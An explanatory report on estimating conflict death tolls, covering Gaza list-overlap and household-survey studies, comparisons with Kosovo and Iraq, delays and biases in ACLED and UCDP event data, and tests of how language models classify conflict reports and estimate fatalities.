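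In the team's simulations, filling in gaps first caused serious errors when a quarter or more of the records were incomplete. Only about 3 per cent of the Gaza records were incomplete, so the simulations are not evidence that the original study was badly wrong. Without the final correction, the team's own method gave 65,294. The paper's abstract puts the true toll about 26 per cent above official statistics, but the team's estimate of 59,441 is 57 per cent above the official figure of 37,877.

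False names are a larger worry than either paper's choice of model. The data cover a period before the ministry removed many of the form's doubtful entries. If 1,000 of the 5,104 people found only on the form had died naturally or were alive in prison, the three-list calculation would give about 56,800 deaths instead of 64,700, so each false name would add about eight deaths to the estimate.

Small overlaps between lists also make estimates unstable. In *Population mortality before and during the COVID-19 epidemic in two Sudanese settings*, three lists from a neighbourhood of El Obeid together named 85 people, with few names in common. The estimated total was 188, with an interval of 114 to 498.

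### Asking households

A household survey can estimate a death toll without a list of the dead. Interviewers ask a random sample of households who has died, and researchers scale up the answers. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such survey of this war to represent Gaza's whole population. Teams from a Palestinian polling centre interviewed 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025.

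The researchers could work in only two of Gaza's five governorates, Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah, because fighting and Israeli restrictions closed off Gaza City, the north and Rafah. But most people from the closed areas had fled to the open ones. The researchers chose 200 sites and interviewed ten households at each: 70 census areas, 41 blocks in shelters such as schools, and 89 blocks of tents. At each shelter or tent block, interviewers accepted only families from a particular closed governorate, so displaced people represented the areas the researchers couldn't reach.

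One adult in each household first listed everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023 and then said what had happened to each person. Making the list first discourages people from adding a dead relative from another household, which might also report the death. Only 58 of the 2,058 eligible households refused to take part.

The survey covered 9,729 people, not counting babies born later, and 393 of them had died violently. The researchers weighted the answers to match the pre-war population by age, sex, home governorate and household size. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 63,600 to 86,800. On average, each violent death in the sample represented about 190 in Gaza.

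The sample contains only 393 violent deaths, so individual sites strongly affect the estimate. One of the ten interview teams recorded 100 of these deaths, and leaving out its data lowers the estimate to 64,100. Spagat and colleagues found that this team had covered heavily attacked areas and shelters that gave priority to bereaved families, and they saw no sign of faulty interviews. Without any weighting, the estimate rises to 85,200.

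The interval does not account for other possible errors. The survey could not count households in which everyone had died, because nobody was left to interview. People who had stayed in the closed areas may have died at a higher rate than those who fled, which could raise the estimate by 7 to 27 per cent. The researchers also counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. Families might have reported too many deaths, but the households in the sample were smaller than average, which suggests that they were not adding relatives from elsewhere.

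### How well the methods agree

The ministry's count for the survey period was 49,090, or 35 per cent below the survey's estimate. The original capture–recapture study found a shortfall of 41 per cent at the end of June 2024, and the reanalysis found 36 per cent. This agreement is good evidence of a large undercount because the methods have different weaknesses. Two of the three lists in the capture–recapture study came from the ministry, while the survey did not use the ministry's death records. Middle East Eye reports a separate Max Planck Institute estimate of 78,318 deaths by the end of 2024.

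The survey also undermines the claim that the ministry invented large numbers of women and children. Women, children and people over 64 made up 56.2 per cent of violent deaths in the survey and 54.0 per cent in the ministry's figures. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* also cites several studies that found no systematic over-reporting. Daily Sabah's *Study puts Gaza death toll over 75,000, challenges inflation claims* reports that a senior Israeli officer told Israeli media in January 2026 that the ministry's toll was broadly accurate, but that the army later said this did not reflect official data.

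Håvard Hegre, one of the survey's authors, told PRIO, a peace research institute, that even the most reliable conflict datasets undercount deaths because they include only those known with certainty.

An earlier projection had suggested that deaths from hunger, disease and the loss of medical care could outnumber violent deaths by four to one. Spagat and colleagues estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths in the first 15 months, only 8,540 more than they would have expected without a war. Their estimate rules out the four-to-one ratio for that period, but not for later. Conditions worsened in 2025, and international experts declared famine in Gaza City that August.

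### How many were civilians

The civilian share of the deaths is less certain than the total, because it also depends on what each person was doing in the war. The ministry says its staff are not equipped to judge this. Armed groups and Israeli intelligence know more, but both have reasons to misstate what they know.

The survey gives a rough minimum for the civilian share of violent deaths. If every man aged 18 to 64 who died violently had been a fighter, and nobody else had, about 56 per cent of the dead would have been civilians. The true minimum is slightly lower because some teenagers fight, but many of the men were certainly civilians.

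At the start of 2025 Israel estimated that it had killed 20,000 fighters. It publishes no figure for civilian deaths. If the Israeli estimate is right, civilians made up 59 per cent of the 49,090 deaths counted by the ministry, or 73 per cent of the 75,200 estimated by the survey. Using the survey's figures, about three in five of the adult men under 65 who died would have been fighters.

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported a much lower count of dead fighters from an Israeli military intelligence database. As of that May, it listed about 8,900 named members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead. The ministry's toll was then about 53,000, which would mean that 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. The Israeli military said the figures were incorrect. The database may well have missed fighters whom Israel could not name, which would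 make the civilian share too high. But the ministry's toll was too low, which has the opposite effect.

A cruder estimate of the civilian share compares deaths among men and women. The survey's figures imply that 32,900 men and 16,600 women aged 18 to 64 died violently. If equal numbers of civilian men and women died, the 16,300 additional men were fighters, and 78 per cent of all the dead were civilians. But civilian men may well have taken more risks, such as searching for food or digging out survivors, in which case fewer of the 16,300 were fighters.

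The gap between these shares is larger when expressed as civilians killed per fighter, which is about 1.4 at 59 per cent and nearly five at 83 per cent. The reported database would trigger a restraint mechanism with a threshold of three civilians per fighter, but the official Israeli figure would not, whichever total the mechanism used.

A person's recorded status can also change years later. In June 2026 the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) began reviewing its records of journalists who died in the war, after Hamas and Islamic Jihad published obituaries that named some of them as combatants. It had removed eight names by then, according to CPJ (2026). On 1 October the Israeli military published a database of 170 dead people it says were militants posing as journalists. Ben Kimon (2026), in *IDF names 170 slain Gaza ‘journalists’ it says served in Hamas*, reports that the military linked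 118 of them to Hamas and 49 to Islamic Jihad.

An armed group's obituary is strong evidence that the person was a member, because the group has an interest in presenting its dead as civilians. It is weaker evidence of what the person did, since groups may also claim the dead to honour them. Under the Red Cross's interpretation of the law, a name on a membership list is not enough to establish whether someone was a civilian.

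### What later records showed in Kosovo and Iraq

In September 1999, three months after the war in Kosovo ended, Spiegel and Salama surveyed 1,197 Kosovo Albanian households. They estimated 12,000 deaths from war injuries, with an interval of 5,500 to 18,300. The Kosovo Memory Book, a register compiled later, names 13,517 people who died or went missing. It covers every ethnic group and a slightly longer period than the survey, so the comparable number is somewhat lower. The survey's central estimate was therefore about right, but anyone using it in 2000 could not have ruled out a toll less than half as high.

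Two surveys of Iraq show how badly household surveys can go wrong. In *The Lancet* in October 2006, Burnham and colleagues estimated 601,000 violent deaths since the March 2003 invasion, with an interval of about 426,000 to 794,000. The Iraq Family Health Survey covered almost the same period and estimated 151,000, with an interval of 104,000 to 223,000.

The intervals do not overlap, so sampling chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. Burnham's team interviewed 1,849 households in 47 clusters, or groups of neighbouring homes. The Family Health Survey interviewed 9,345 households in nearly a thousand clusters. One bomb can kill people in several neighbouring homes, so a survey with few clusters may by chance include too many bombed streets or too few. Critics also argued that Burnham's interviewers had favoured homes near main roads, where attacks were more common. The American Association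 for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham in 2009 for refusing to disclose basic details of the method.

The larger survey also had problems. Its teams could not reach about a tenth of their clusters, mostly in very violent areas, and the researchers filled the gap with ratios from a news-based count. People may also have hidden deaths from interviewers who worked for the government. The lower figure is more credible, but Iraq has no complete register like Kosovo's to check it against.

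The Gaza survey is closer to the larger Iraqi survey than to Burnham's. It used 200 sites, and its data and code are public. The overlap studies also give it independent support, which neither Iraqi survey had.

### Which figures arrived in time

| Source | Violent deaths (95 per cent interval) | Period ends | First public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza Health Ministry | 37,877 | 30 June 2024 | Updated throughout the war |
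| Jamaluddine and colleagues | 64,260 (55,298–78,525) | 30 June 2024 | 9 January 2025 |
| Dulce Rubio and colleagues | 59,441 (50,708–68,173) | 30 June 2024 | 2026 |
| Spagat and colleagues | 75,200 (63,600–86,800) | 5 January 2025 | June 2025 |
| Spiegel and Salama, Kosovo | 12,000 (5,500–18,300) | June 1999 | 2000 |
| Burnham and colleagues, Iraq | 601,000 (426,000–794,000) | July 2006 | October 2006 |
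| Iraq Family Health Survey | 151,000 (104,000–223,000) | June 2006 | January 2008 |

Only the ministry's count was available throughout the fighting in Gaza. The *Lancet* study appeared days before the ceasefire of January 2025, so it could have informed the decision to resume the war that March. The household survey took a week to carry out, but its results became public only in June 2025, in the preprint *Violent and Nonviolent Death Tolls for the Gaza War*, four months before the October ceasefire. The journal version and the reanalysis came after that ceasefire. In Iraq, the estimate that appeared faster was less reliable.

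The ministry's figure for a past date can also rise. DW's report on the survey's first results gave the official count for the period as 45,650, while the February 2026 article uses 49,090. Late registrations may explain the increase. In December 2026, the official toll was still slightly below the survey's central estimate for January 2025.

A death toll cannot replace an estimate of who is near a particular target. Israel's military has made such estimates using mobile phones. But the toll could trigger a wider restraint, such as a halt to arms deliveries.

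Suppose a government had decided in 2023 to halt deliveries once violent deaths in Gaza passed 50,000. The ministry's toll passed that mark in the spring of 2025. Even the low end of the *Lancet* study's interval for the end of June 2024, about nine months earlier, was above 50,000, but nobody had that estimate until January 2025.

The government could have reduced the delay by multiplying the official count by a correction factor. The survey implies a factor of about 1.5, which would have triggered the halt at an official count of about 33,000, before the end of June 2024. But nobody knew the right factor in 2023, and it changed during the war. Airwars' comparison for the first three weeks, when the hospital network still worked, suggests a factor of about 1.3. The *Lancet* study, which covers the months after the network collapsed, implies 1.7.

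## Conflict databases: which killings are reported, and how late

Most wars have no list of named dead like Gaza's. A program that monitors these wars usually works from lists of events, such as a clash on a road or a bombing in a market, each with a date, a place and a number of deaths. Two projects maintain the lists that researchers use most. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED) publishes new records every week. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) covers organised violence since 1989 and issues preliminary updates every month. Both rely mainly on people to read the reports, though software increasingly does similar work.

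### From a news story to a row of data

Suppose a local radio station reports that gunmen killed "many" villagers on Tuesday, somewhere north of a market town. A coder turns this into a date, coordinates, the armed groups involved, a type of violence and a number of deaths. UCDP's coders have an internal table for vague words, in which "many" becomes 3 and "dozens" becomes 24. They know that a 3 in the data often means "3 or more", while a 4 is more likely to be a real count (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024, *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars*). A program that reads the file will treat both numbers the same way unless its designers knew about the table.

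UCDP gives each event a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths. The range reflects coding rules and the reliability of the sources, and is not a confidence interval. When in doubt, the coders choose the lower number. In about half of the records, the low and best estimates are the same. When both are zero but the high estimate is positive, it can mean that people died but the coders were unsure who killed them or whether the killing fits UCDP's definitions. A monitor that uses only the best estimate would treat such a record as an event without deaths.

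Researchers already train forecasting models on these records. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) divides Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares, each roughly 55 kilometres across at the equator, and predicts monthly deaths in each square up to a year ahead. Its models first estimate the chance of any deaths and then how many there might be, and they give probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of a single number. But they predict the number of deaths UCDP recorded, so if nobody reports the killings in a square, a forecast of zero counts as correct.

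### How long events take to appear

Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, measured ACLED's delays by downloading the database every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and looking for African events that were missing from earlier copies. They needed the earlier copies because a record's timestamp changes whenever somebody edits it, so the latest version doesn't show when an event first appeared. After leaving out countries with very few events, they had about 52,800 newly reported events, at least half of which had killed nobody.

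The first copy had 445 events for the week beginning 17 June 2024, and the copy from 24 December had 870 for the same week. A chart of the June data would have shown violence falling steeply at the end, but most of that fall would have disappeared once the chart was redrawn with the December data.

More than half of events appeared in ACLED within two weeks, about 84 per cent within 20 weeks and about 90 per cent within 100. Many of the very late additions come from bulk uploads of old events. On 28 January 2025, for example, ACLED added 3,901 events from South Sudan, all from one source and all more than 40 weeks old. A monitor that counted records by the date they arrived would have issued an alert about this old fighting. Razakason and colleagues removed the largest batches and followed the remaining events for up to 20 weeks.

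To find out what lengthens the delay, they estimated the chance that an event not yet in the database would enter it in a given week. An event that took four weeks to appear supplies four observations, three weeks in which it did not enter and one in which it did. Medical researchers analyse survival times in much the same way. The method can separate the effects of factors that tend to occur together, such as censorship and poor internet access.

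Deadlier events generally appeared sooner. Protests also appeared quickly, probably because their organisers want publicity. Explosions and remote violence, a category that includes shelling and air strikes, appeared later than battles and protests in the raw data for the first ten weeks. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between countries, battles and violence against civilians were the slowest to appear. Those differences therefore seem to explain some of the early lag in reports of explosions.

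Events generally entered the database later in countries with more government censorship and no reliable internet access. The weekly rate at which events entered was about 19 per cent higher in democracies than in closed autocracies, but about 19 per cent lower in electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair.

More surprisingly, delays were longer where journalists censored themselves less. Razakason and colleagues suggest that heavy self-censorship may keep some events out of the news altogether, while freer media publish them after checking. If so, a country where only the most obvious news gets published could have a short average delay, because the study could measure delays only for events that were eventually reported.

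Delays also differed between countries at war. In Sudan, many events appeared in the first five weeks, fewer around week 15, and then more again. In Cameroon, the weekly chance of appearing peaked around week 13. A correction for delay based on the average for Africa would be wrong for both countries.

### Correcting for the delay, and the problem of a blackout

Epidemiologists faced the same problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the latest case counts were always incomplete. Their solution was nowcasting, which estimates the present from incomplete data by using the pattern of past delays. Razakason and colleagues describe the delays but do not offer a correction. The simplest one would be:

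estimated events = events recorded so far / share normally recorded by this age

For the week of 17 June, the first copy held 445 of the 870 events recorded by December, or 51 per cent. If a copy made equally soon after a later week held 400 events for that week, dividing by 0.51 would give a corrected count of about 780.

Even this crude correction is better than none. Suppose a government restricts air strikes in a region and lifts the restriction once weekly violence has fallen by 45 per cent. If 870 events happen every week, the newest week will always show about 445, an apparent fall of 49 per cent. Without the correction, the government would lift the restriction at the first check.

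The factor has to match the age of the data and the quantity being corrected. A factor for events a week or two old would be too high for events a month old. It would probably also be too high for deaths, since the deadliest events tend to enter the database first. The 1.96 figure is a little low if ACLED has added more events for that June week since December.

The correction fails when the delay changes. Suppose the army cuts the phone network, so that witnesses have to travel to report what they saw. The table uses invented numbers to compare three possible weeks.

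| What happened | Actual events | Share recorded at first | First count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence halved, phones working | 435 | 51% | 222 | 435 |
| Violence unchanged, phones cut | 870 | 25.5% | 222 | 435 |
| Violence up by half, phones cut | 1,305 | 17% | 222 | 435 |

The monitor gets the same number each time, but the correction is right only for the first week. A margin of error wouldn't help much. If events entered the database independently of one another, the usual 95 per cent interval around 435 would run from about 395 to 475, far from the true number in either blackout. The interval covers chance variation in which reports arrive early, but it is calculated as if the average delay hadn't changed.

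Later copies of the database would expose the error if the delayed reports arrived. A monitor that has to produce an estimate this week could use separate evidence to check whether phones and internet connections are working, and stop applying the usual factor when they are not. It would then have no reliable estimate, which is more useful to an analyst than a precise but wrong one.

### Killings that never enter the record

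Nowcasting can estimate how many killings will be reported late, but not how many will never be reported, because those don't appear in any version of the database. Finding them requires a second source, as it did in Gaza.

Christian Davenport and Patrick Ball compared three kinds of source for Guatemala between 1977 and 1995: newspapers, documents from human rights groups and interviews with eyewitnesses. According to a summary by Razakason and colleagues, newspapers concentrated on the cities and missed much of the rural violence, which was expensive to cover, less interesting to their readers and sensitive under censorship. Human rights groups emphasised events with many victims and often reported late. The interviews gave a mainly rural picture.

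Using more sources helps, provided they are independent. ACLED found that, among events it had coded from several levels of source, such as local and international media, 73 per cent took place outside cities, the highest share for any kind of sourcing. It also noted that international media may rely on national publications, and those on local ones, so circular reporting can occur here too.

#### Remote places

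US and coalition forces in Afghanistan kept a database of incidents with GPS locations, which allows an unusual check on news reports. Weidmann (2015), in *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, compared this database with events that UCDP had coded from international news. Weidmann writes in Good Authority, a political science website, that the study matched 1,077 events from 2008 and 2009, all deadly violence between the Taliban and coalition forces.

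Only about half of the news-based locations were within 15 kilometres of the place the military had recorded. The errors grew with distance from densely populated areas, as fewer people see what happens in remote places. Errors were smaller for roadside bombs than for gunfights, probably because more people can safely look at the scene afterwards. An error of 15 kilometres may not matter to a forecast for squares 55 kilometres wide, but it could easily lead a monitor to link a killing to the wrong village or air strike.

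The death counts were better, with news and military figures agreeing in about half of the cases and neither source consistently higher. The military had its own reasons to misclassify the dead, for instance by recording civilians as insurgents, but this would affect Weidmann's comparison less because it used total casualties.

But all of these events had reached the news. Vesco and colleagues cite a later study by Weidmann, which found that international media had reported only 28.5 per cent of deadly insurgent attacks in Afghanistan in 2008. The recorded facts can be fairly accurate even when most attacks are missing.

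#### Places without phones

Which killings are reported depends partly on whether somebody contacts a reporter. Pierskalla and Hollenbach argued in 2013 that mobile phones increase political violence in Africa by making it easier for armed groups to organise. They found more recorded violence in areas with mobile coverage. But phones also make it easier to report an attack, so the same pattern could appear even if violence were equally common everywhere.

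*A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) tested this with the Afghan military data, which include almost all insurgent attacks. Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to appear in international news. Phone coverage seemed to increase violence when Weidmann looked only at reported attacks, but the effect disappeared when he used the full military data.

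No comparable military record exists for Africa, so Weidmann used an indirect test. An attack that kills 20 people will probably make the news with or without a phone signal, so if better reporting explains the pattern, the apparent effect of phones should shrink as attacks get deadlier. Weidmann found that it did shrink in the African data.

Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied in *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data* (2017). According to Razakason and colleagues, they found that the effect stayed stable as attacks got deadlier. They also added invented events to areas without coverage to imitate unreported attacks. Phones still appeared to increase violence even when they assumed that 25 per cent of events in those areas were missing.

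The simulation makes it less likely that modest under-reporting explains the whole effect. It is doubtful that 25 per cent is a severe enough test, given that more than 70 per cent of deadly attacks in the Afghan data never reached international news. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because UCDP normally uses more than international news and the argument depends on the difference in reporting between places with and without phones. Still, the African data contain no direct evidence that this difference is as small as the simulation assumes.

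Both sides agree that small attacks are more likely to go unreported where there is no phone coverage, and this matters more to a monitor than their disagreement. Recorded violence can therefore rise when a phone mast is built, or fall when one is destroyed, even if the actual violence has not changed.

#### Small events

The number of victims affects both whether an event is recorded and how quickly. In *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict*, Price and Ball (2014) cite a comparison of the US military's database for Iraq with Iraq Body Count, which is compiled largely from the media. Of the events that killed at least 20 people, 94.1 per cent probably appeared in both databases, compared with 17.4 per cent of those that killed one person.

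These percentages measure overlap, not reporting rates, but a difference this large implies that at least one of the databases missed many killings with one victim. Price and Ball found a similar pattern within Iraq Body Count. Nearly a third of the killings with one victim had only one source, so the database would have missed each of them if one editor had decided not to run the story. Almost none had three or more sources, while larger events tended to have several.

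This bias can make one side in a war look worse than another. If one armed group sets off car bombs in markets and another takes people from their homes at night, a monitor that ranks the groups by recorded deaths will probably understate the second group's share of the killings.

Incomplete reporting can also hide a gradual increase in killings. Price and Ball compared four lists of people killed in the Syrian governorate of Tartus. All four peak in May 2013, the month of an alleged massacre in Banias. Three show little violence before or after the peak. In the fourth, recorded killings had risen every month for a year before it. An analyst with only the first three lists would have seen an isolated massacre in a fairly safe area, and might have sent aid workers there or saved the aid for somewhere else.

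### When reporting fails as violence rises

Reporting can get worse when it matters most. *Documents of war* (Price, Gohdes and Ball, 2015) compares the killings that Syrian human rights groups recorded during the war with an estimate of the total, based on the overlap between the groups' lists, as in the Gaza studies. *Why Just Counting the Dead in Syria Won't Bring Them Justice* (Ball, 2016) describes the results for two governorates between December 2012 and March 2013.

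Recorded and estimated killings rose and fell together in Homs, but in Hama recorded killings dropped between December and January while the estimated total increased. Rebel forces had begun a major offensive in Hama in mid-December. Ball suggests that the fighting may have kept observers away, or that secret executions may have increased. The size of the increase is uncertain because the estimate depends on assumptions about how the lists are related, but a monitor relying on recorded deaths would have wrongly concluded that killings were falling.

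A fairly ordinary loss of coverage can make the recorded toll fall while the real toll rises. Suppose 1,000 people die in December and observers record 60 per cent of the deaths. In January 1,500 people die, but observers record only 30 per cent. The recorded toll falls by a quarter, from 600 to 450, while the real toll rises by half. Price and Ball point out that the recorded tolls for two months are comparable only if observers recorded the same share of deaths in both, and nobody knows that share without a separate estimate of the total.

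### How many deaths does a recorded number stand for?

Even when a database includes an event, the death toll it records may be wrong. Vesco and colleagues, whose team includes UCDP researchers, questioned UCDP's coders to estimate the size of these errors. Fifteen coders took part in a workshop, and 13 completed a survey in May and June 2023. For recorded tolls from 0 to 100,000, they judged the likelihood that the true toll fell within various intervals. In one example, a coder looking at a record of 13 deaths gave a 64 per cent chance that 13 was correct and a 19 per cent chance that the true toll was between 14 and 24.

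The researchers then used the answers to fit a formula for any recorded toll. It combines the chance that the record is exactly right with a lopsided curve, called a Gumbel distribution, which allows for much higher tolls. For a record of 10 deaths, their published equations give about a 45 per cent chance that the true toll is 10, an average of about 15, and a 10 per cent chance that it is 25 or more.

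A restraint mechanism could use the fitted distribution as well as the recorded number of deaths. Suppose it acts when a strike kills at least 20 people. If 10 deaths are recorded, the mechanism would treat the strike as well below the threshold based on that number alone, but the fitted distribution gives about a one in five chance that the strike killed at least 20. The designers could have an analyst look again whenever that chance exceeds, say, 10 per cent, and keep the automatic halt for cases where it is much higher.

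The coders thought small events were the most under-reported in relative terms. They estimated that the true toll was, on average, more than double the recorded one for events with one recorded death, and about 30 per cent higher for events with 100. Above roughly 23,000 deaths, they expected the records to be slightly too high on average. The corrected total for a whole war therefore depends on the sizes of its events. For Syria in 2020–2022, where most events were small, the estimate was almost 60 per cent above UCDP's figure. For Ethiopia in the same years, where a single record accounts for about 75,000 deaths, the estimate was close to UCDP's figure, but with about a 10 per cent chance that the true toll was at least 10,000 higher and a similar chance that it was at least 10,000 lower.

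Vesco and colleagues' final model leaves out information quality, so its narrow range for Syria must come from the sizes of the events, although they connect it with the good information available there. The simulation also draws each event's error separately, which lets errors in hundreds of small events cancel out. If all the sources in a region err in the same direction, the errors won't cancel, and the range should be wider.

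A more basic weakness is that the distributions describe what the coders believe, and nobody has checked them against complete records. Weidmann's Afghan comparison partly supports them. News and military counts agreed in about half of the cases, which is close to the coders' judgement for small events. But when the counts differed, either one could be higher, whereas the coders expected the true toll to be higher than the reported one. The coders may be too pessimistic about the records, or Afghan battles with coalition forces may have been easier to count than killings of villagers with no army nearby, because each battle produced a military report. The method also adjusts deaths only in recorded events, so it leaves out any massacre that no source reported.

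### When the count falls

A falling count can mean that fewer people are dying or that fewer people can report the deaths. The mix of small and large events can help tell which. Lost coverage should remove small events first, because large ones get attention even in places that are hard to reach.

Suppose that in a normal month a region has 100 killings of a single person and ten attacks that kill 20 people each. The database records 40 of the single killings and nine of the large attacks, so it shows 49 events with an average of 4.5 deaths. After phone service stops, the database records only ten of the single killings and eight of the large attacks, although the violence has not changed. The number of recorded events falls to 18, and the average rises to 9.4 deaths. If all kinds of violence had fallen in the same proportion, the average would have stayed about the same.

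The clue isn't conclusive, because an armed group may have switched from shootings to bombings. But if the phone network is also down, or local sources have stopped publishing, there would be good reason to distrust the decline.

A rise in the count can also be misleading if it follows a bulk upload or the arrival of new observers, but an analyst can check the dates and sources of the new records. A fall is harder to check because unreported killings leave no records in the database. A rule that lifts a restriction when recorded violence drops should therefore also require evidence that people in the area can still report it. Otherwise, an army could get the restriction lifted by cutting the phone lines.

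## Language models that read conflict reports

A language model can turn a news story into a row of data in seconds, and can do so for every outlet in a country at once. This could shorten the delay between a killing and its appearance in a database. But a monitor that used this data would depend on how well the model handles loaded wording and conflicting sources, which even human coders find hard.

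### Battles or attacks on civilians

When soldiers kill ten people in a village, ACLED records the event as a battle if the dead were fighting for an armed group, and as violence against civilians if they were not. For a monitor that looks for attacks on civilians, this label can matter more than the exact death toll.

In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested six models on 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon. Half of the events in each country involved state forces and half involved other armed groups. Each model read ACLED's short description of an event and chose one of six categories. An answer counted as correct if it matched ACLED's label.

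Four of the models were general-purpose ones with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training. They are far weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores don't show what the best models can do. These models are still relevant to users such as an aid group that has to keep witness accounts on its own computers. Muki and Owolabi made the other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, by further training existing models on 81,104 ACLED events from Africa.

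| Model | Accuracy, Cameroon | Accuracy, Nigeria | Battles labelled as violence against civilians, Cameroon | Battles labelled as violence against civilians, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.8% | 65.4% | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.8% | 78.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 79.3% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66.2% | 76.0% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 94.3% | 97.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
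| AfroConfliLLAMA | 96.4% | 97.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Gemma labelled 62 of Cameroon's 339 battles (18.29 per cent) as violence against civilians, but it labelled none of the 362 attacks on civilians as battles. Errors of this kind can produce many false alarms where battles are much more common than attacks on civilians. In a region with 900 battles and 100 attacks on civilians in a year, the monitor would wrongly flag about 165 battles at Gemma's Cameroon rate, which is more than the number of real attacks.

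Putting worked examples in the prompt didn't reliably help. Gemma's rate in Cameroon fell to 6.5 per cent with three examples but rose to 10 per cent with five. OLMo's rose from 4.1 per cent with no examples to 11.2 per cent with five.

On the Nigerian events, Llama applied the violence label to state forces 36 percentage points less often than to other groups. State forces may really have attacked civilians less often in this sample, though Muki and Owolabi treat the gap as bias. AfroConfliBERT, which matched ACLED on 97.2 per cent of the Nigerian events, had a gap of 31 points. Its 28 errors could account for at most about six of those points, so most of its gap must already be in ACLED's labels.

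A fairer test takes only the events that ACLED labels as violence against civilians and counts how many a model finds. In Nigeria, Mistral's detection rate was 22.5 percentage points lower when state forces were responsible, so a monitor using it would understate their share of the killings. Llama had no such gap there. OLMo found a smaller share of state attacks than of other attacks in Nigeria but a larger share in Cameroon, so a correction based on one country could make the other's figures less accurate.

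### Loaded words

Muki and Owolabi also tested whether inserting phrases into the descriptions changed the models' answers. For Nigeria, "unprovoked" changed 21.1 per cent of answers and "using excessive force" changed 19.3 per cent, averaged over all six models. Neutral edits, such as replacing "said" with "stated", changed 4.4 per cent. The two loaded phrases changed 34.2 per cent of OLMo's answers and 7.9 per cent of AfroConfliBERT's.

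The paper's highest figure is 66.7 per cent, for "violating human rights" in Cameroon. It comes from only six answers, apparently one event read by each of the six models. The two phrases that had a clear effect in Nigeria had no clear effect in Cameroon, where neutral edits alone changed 12.2 per cent of answers.

Some of these changes are defensible. If the writer is trustworthy, "unprovoked" is evidence about who started the shooting. But either side's press office can easily add the word, and a model given only the description can't identify who added it.

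Asking the model for its reasons may not reveal that inserted wording changed its answer. Muki and Owolabi examined Mistral's changed answers for Cameroon and found a new reason in 81.2 per cent of cases, but a mention of the inserted wording in only 8.3 per cent.

Raw news reports would probably be harder to classify than these descriptions. An ACLED coder has already compared the sources and written one account in ACLED's usual phrasing, which the two specially trained models had seen many thousands of times. In 8 of the 20 events examined for AfroConfliBERT, a punctuation mark influenced its answer more than any other part of the text. The model's accuracy could fall considerably on a radio transcript.

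### The same air strike in two languages

A model can also answer from its training alone, without being given a report. For *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) randomly selected 50 Israeli air strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish air strikes on Kurds from UCDP's records. They asked GPT-3.5 how many people each strike had killed, 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

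The estimates were 34 per cent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 points) and 33 per cent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (±12 points). Each percentage is the difference between the two answers divided by their average, so if the Arabic answer were 100 deaths, a typical Hebrew answer would be about 71. In the attackers' languages, GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened or to describe another event. Counting those answers as zero deaths would widen the average gap to more than 50 per cent.

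The higher number can be wrong. For the strikes that Steinert and Kazenwadel could trace in Arabic news, the model's Arabic answers were well above the reported tolls, which roughly matched UCDP's. The model seems to have confused small strikes with deadlier, more famous ones. In Turkish, it often answered that 13 Turkish soldiers had died in a cave, a garbled version of the killing of captives by Kurdish militants in 2021. Averaging the answers from both languages would not correct errors like these.

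A smaller test of GPT-4, with ten strikes per conflict, had a similar result, though GPT-4 gave fewer exact figures. A monitor can rely less on the model's memory by giving the model documents to read. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) found that this improved conflict forecasts by GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. But the model then has to deal with documents that contradict each other.

### Do stronger models do better?

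Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2, on collections of news articles. They inserted two statements, often in different languages, that contradicted each other, for example by naming different people as editor of the same newspaper. When they asked for the name, GPT-5.2 gave both names in none of 2,400 tests with short collections and in 13 of 2,400 with long ones.

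The test was harsh because the prompt told the models to answer with only a name, and those capable of extended reasoning ran at their lowest setting. But in a smaller set of tests without that instruction, the models still left most contradictions unmentioned. Most of the models were less likely to choose the Russian version, and they tended to favour the version in the language of the prompt. Östling and Kurfalı also cite research in which top models found about 60 per cent of inserted contradictions when told to look for them. None of this work was about death tolls, but a monitor that prompts a model for "the number killed" is also requesting a single answer.

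More recent models can also rely on what they have learned about a place over the images they are given. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, tested 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on satellite images of places hit by disasters. Some of the images were taken before the disaster, when every building was intact. Naming the place raised the share of intact scenes that the models reported as damaged from 7.4 to 12.6 per cent. For GPT-6.1 Sol the increase was 12.1 percentage points. When given the place name and the date of the disaster, the models even reported damage in 9.2 per cent of answers about a plain grey image.

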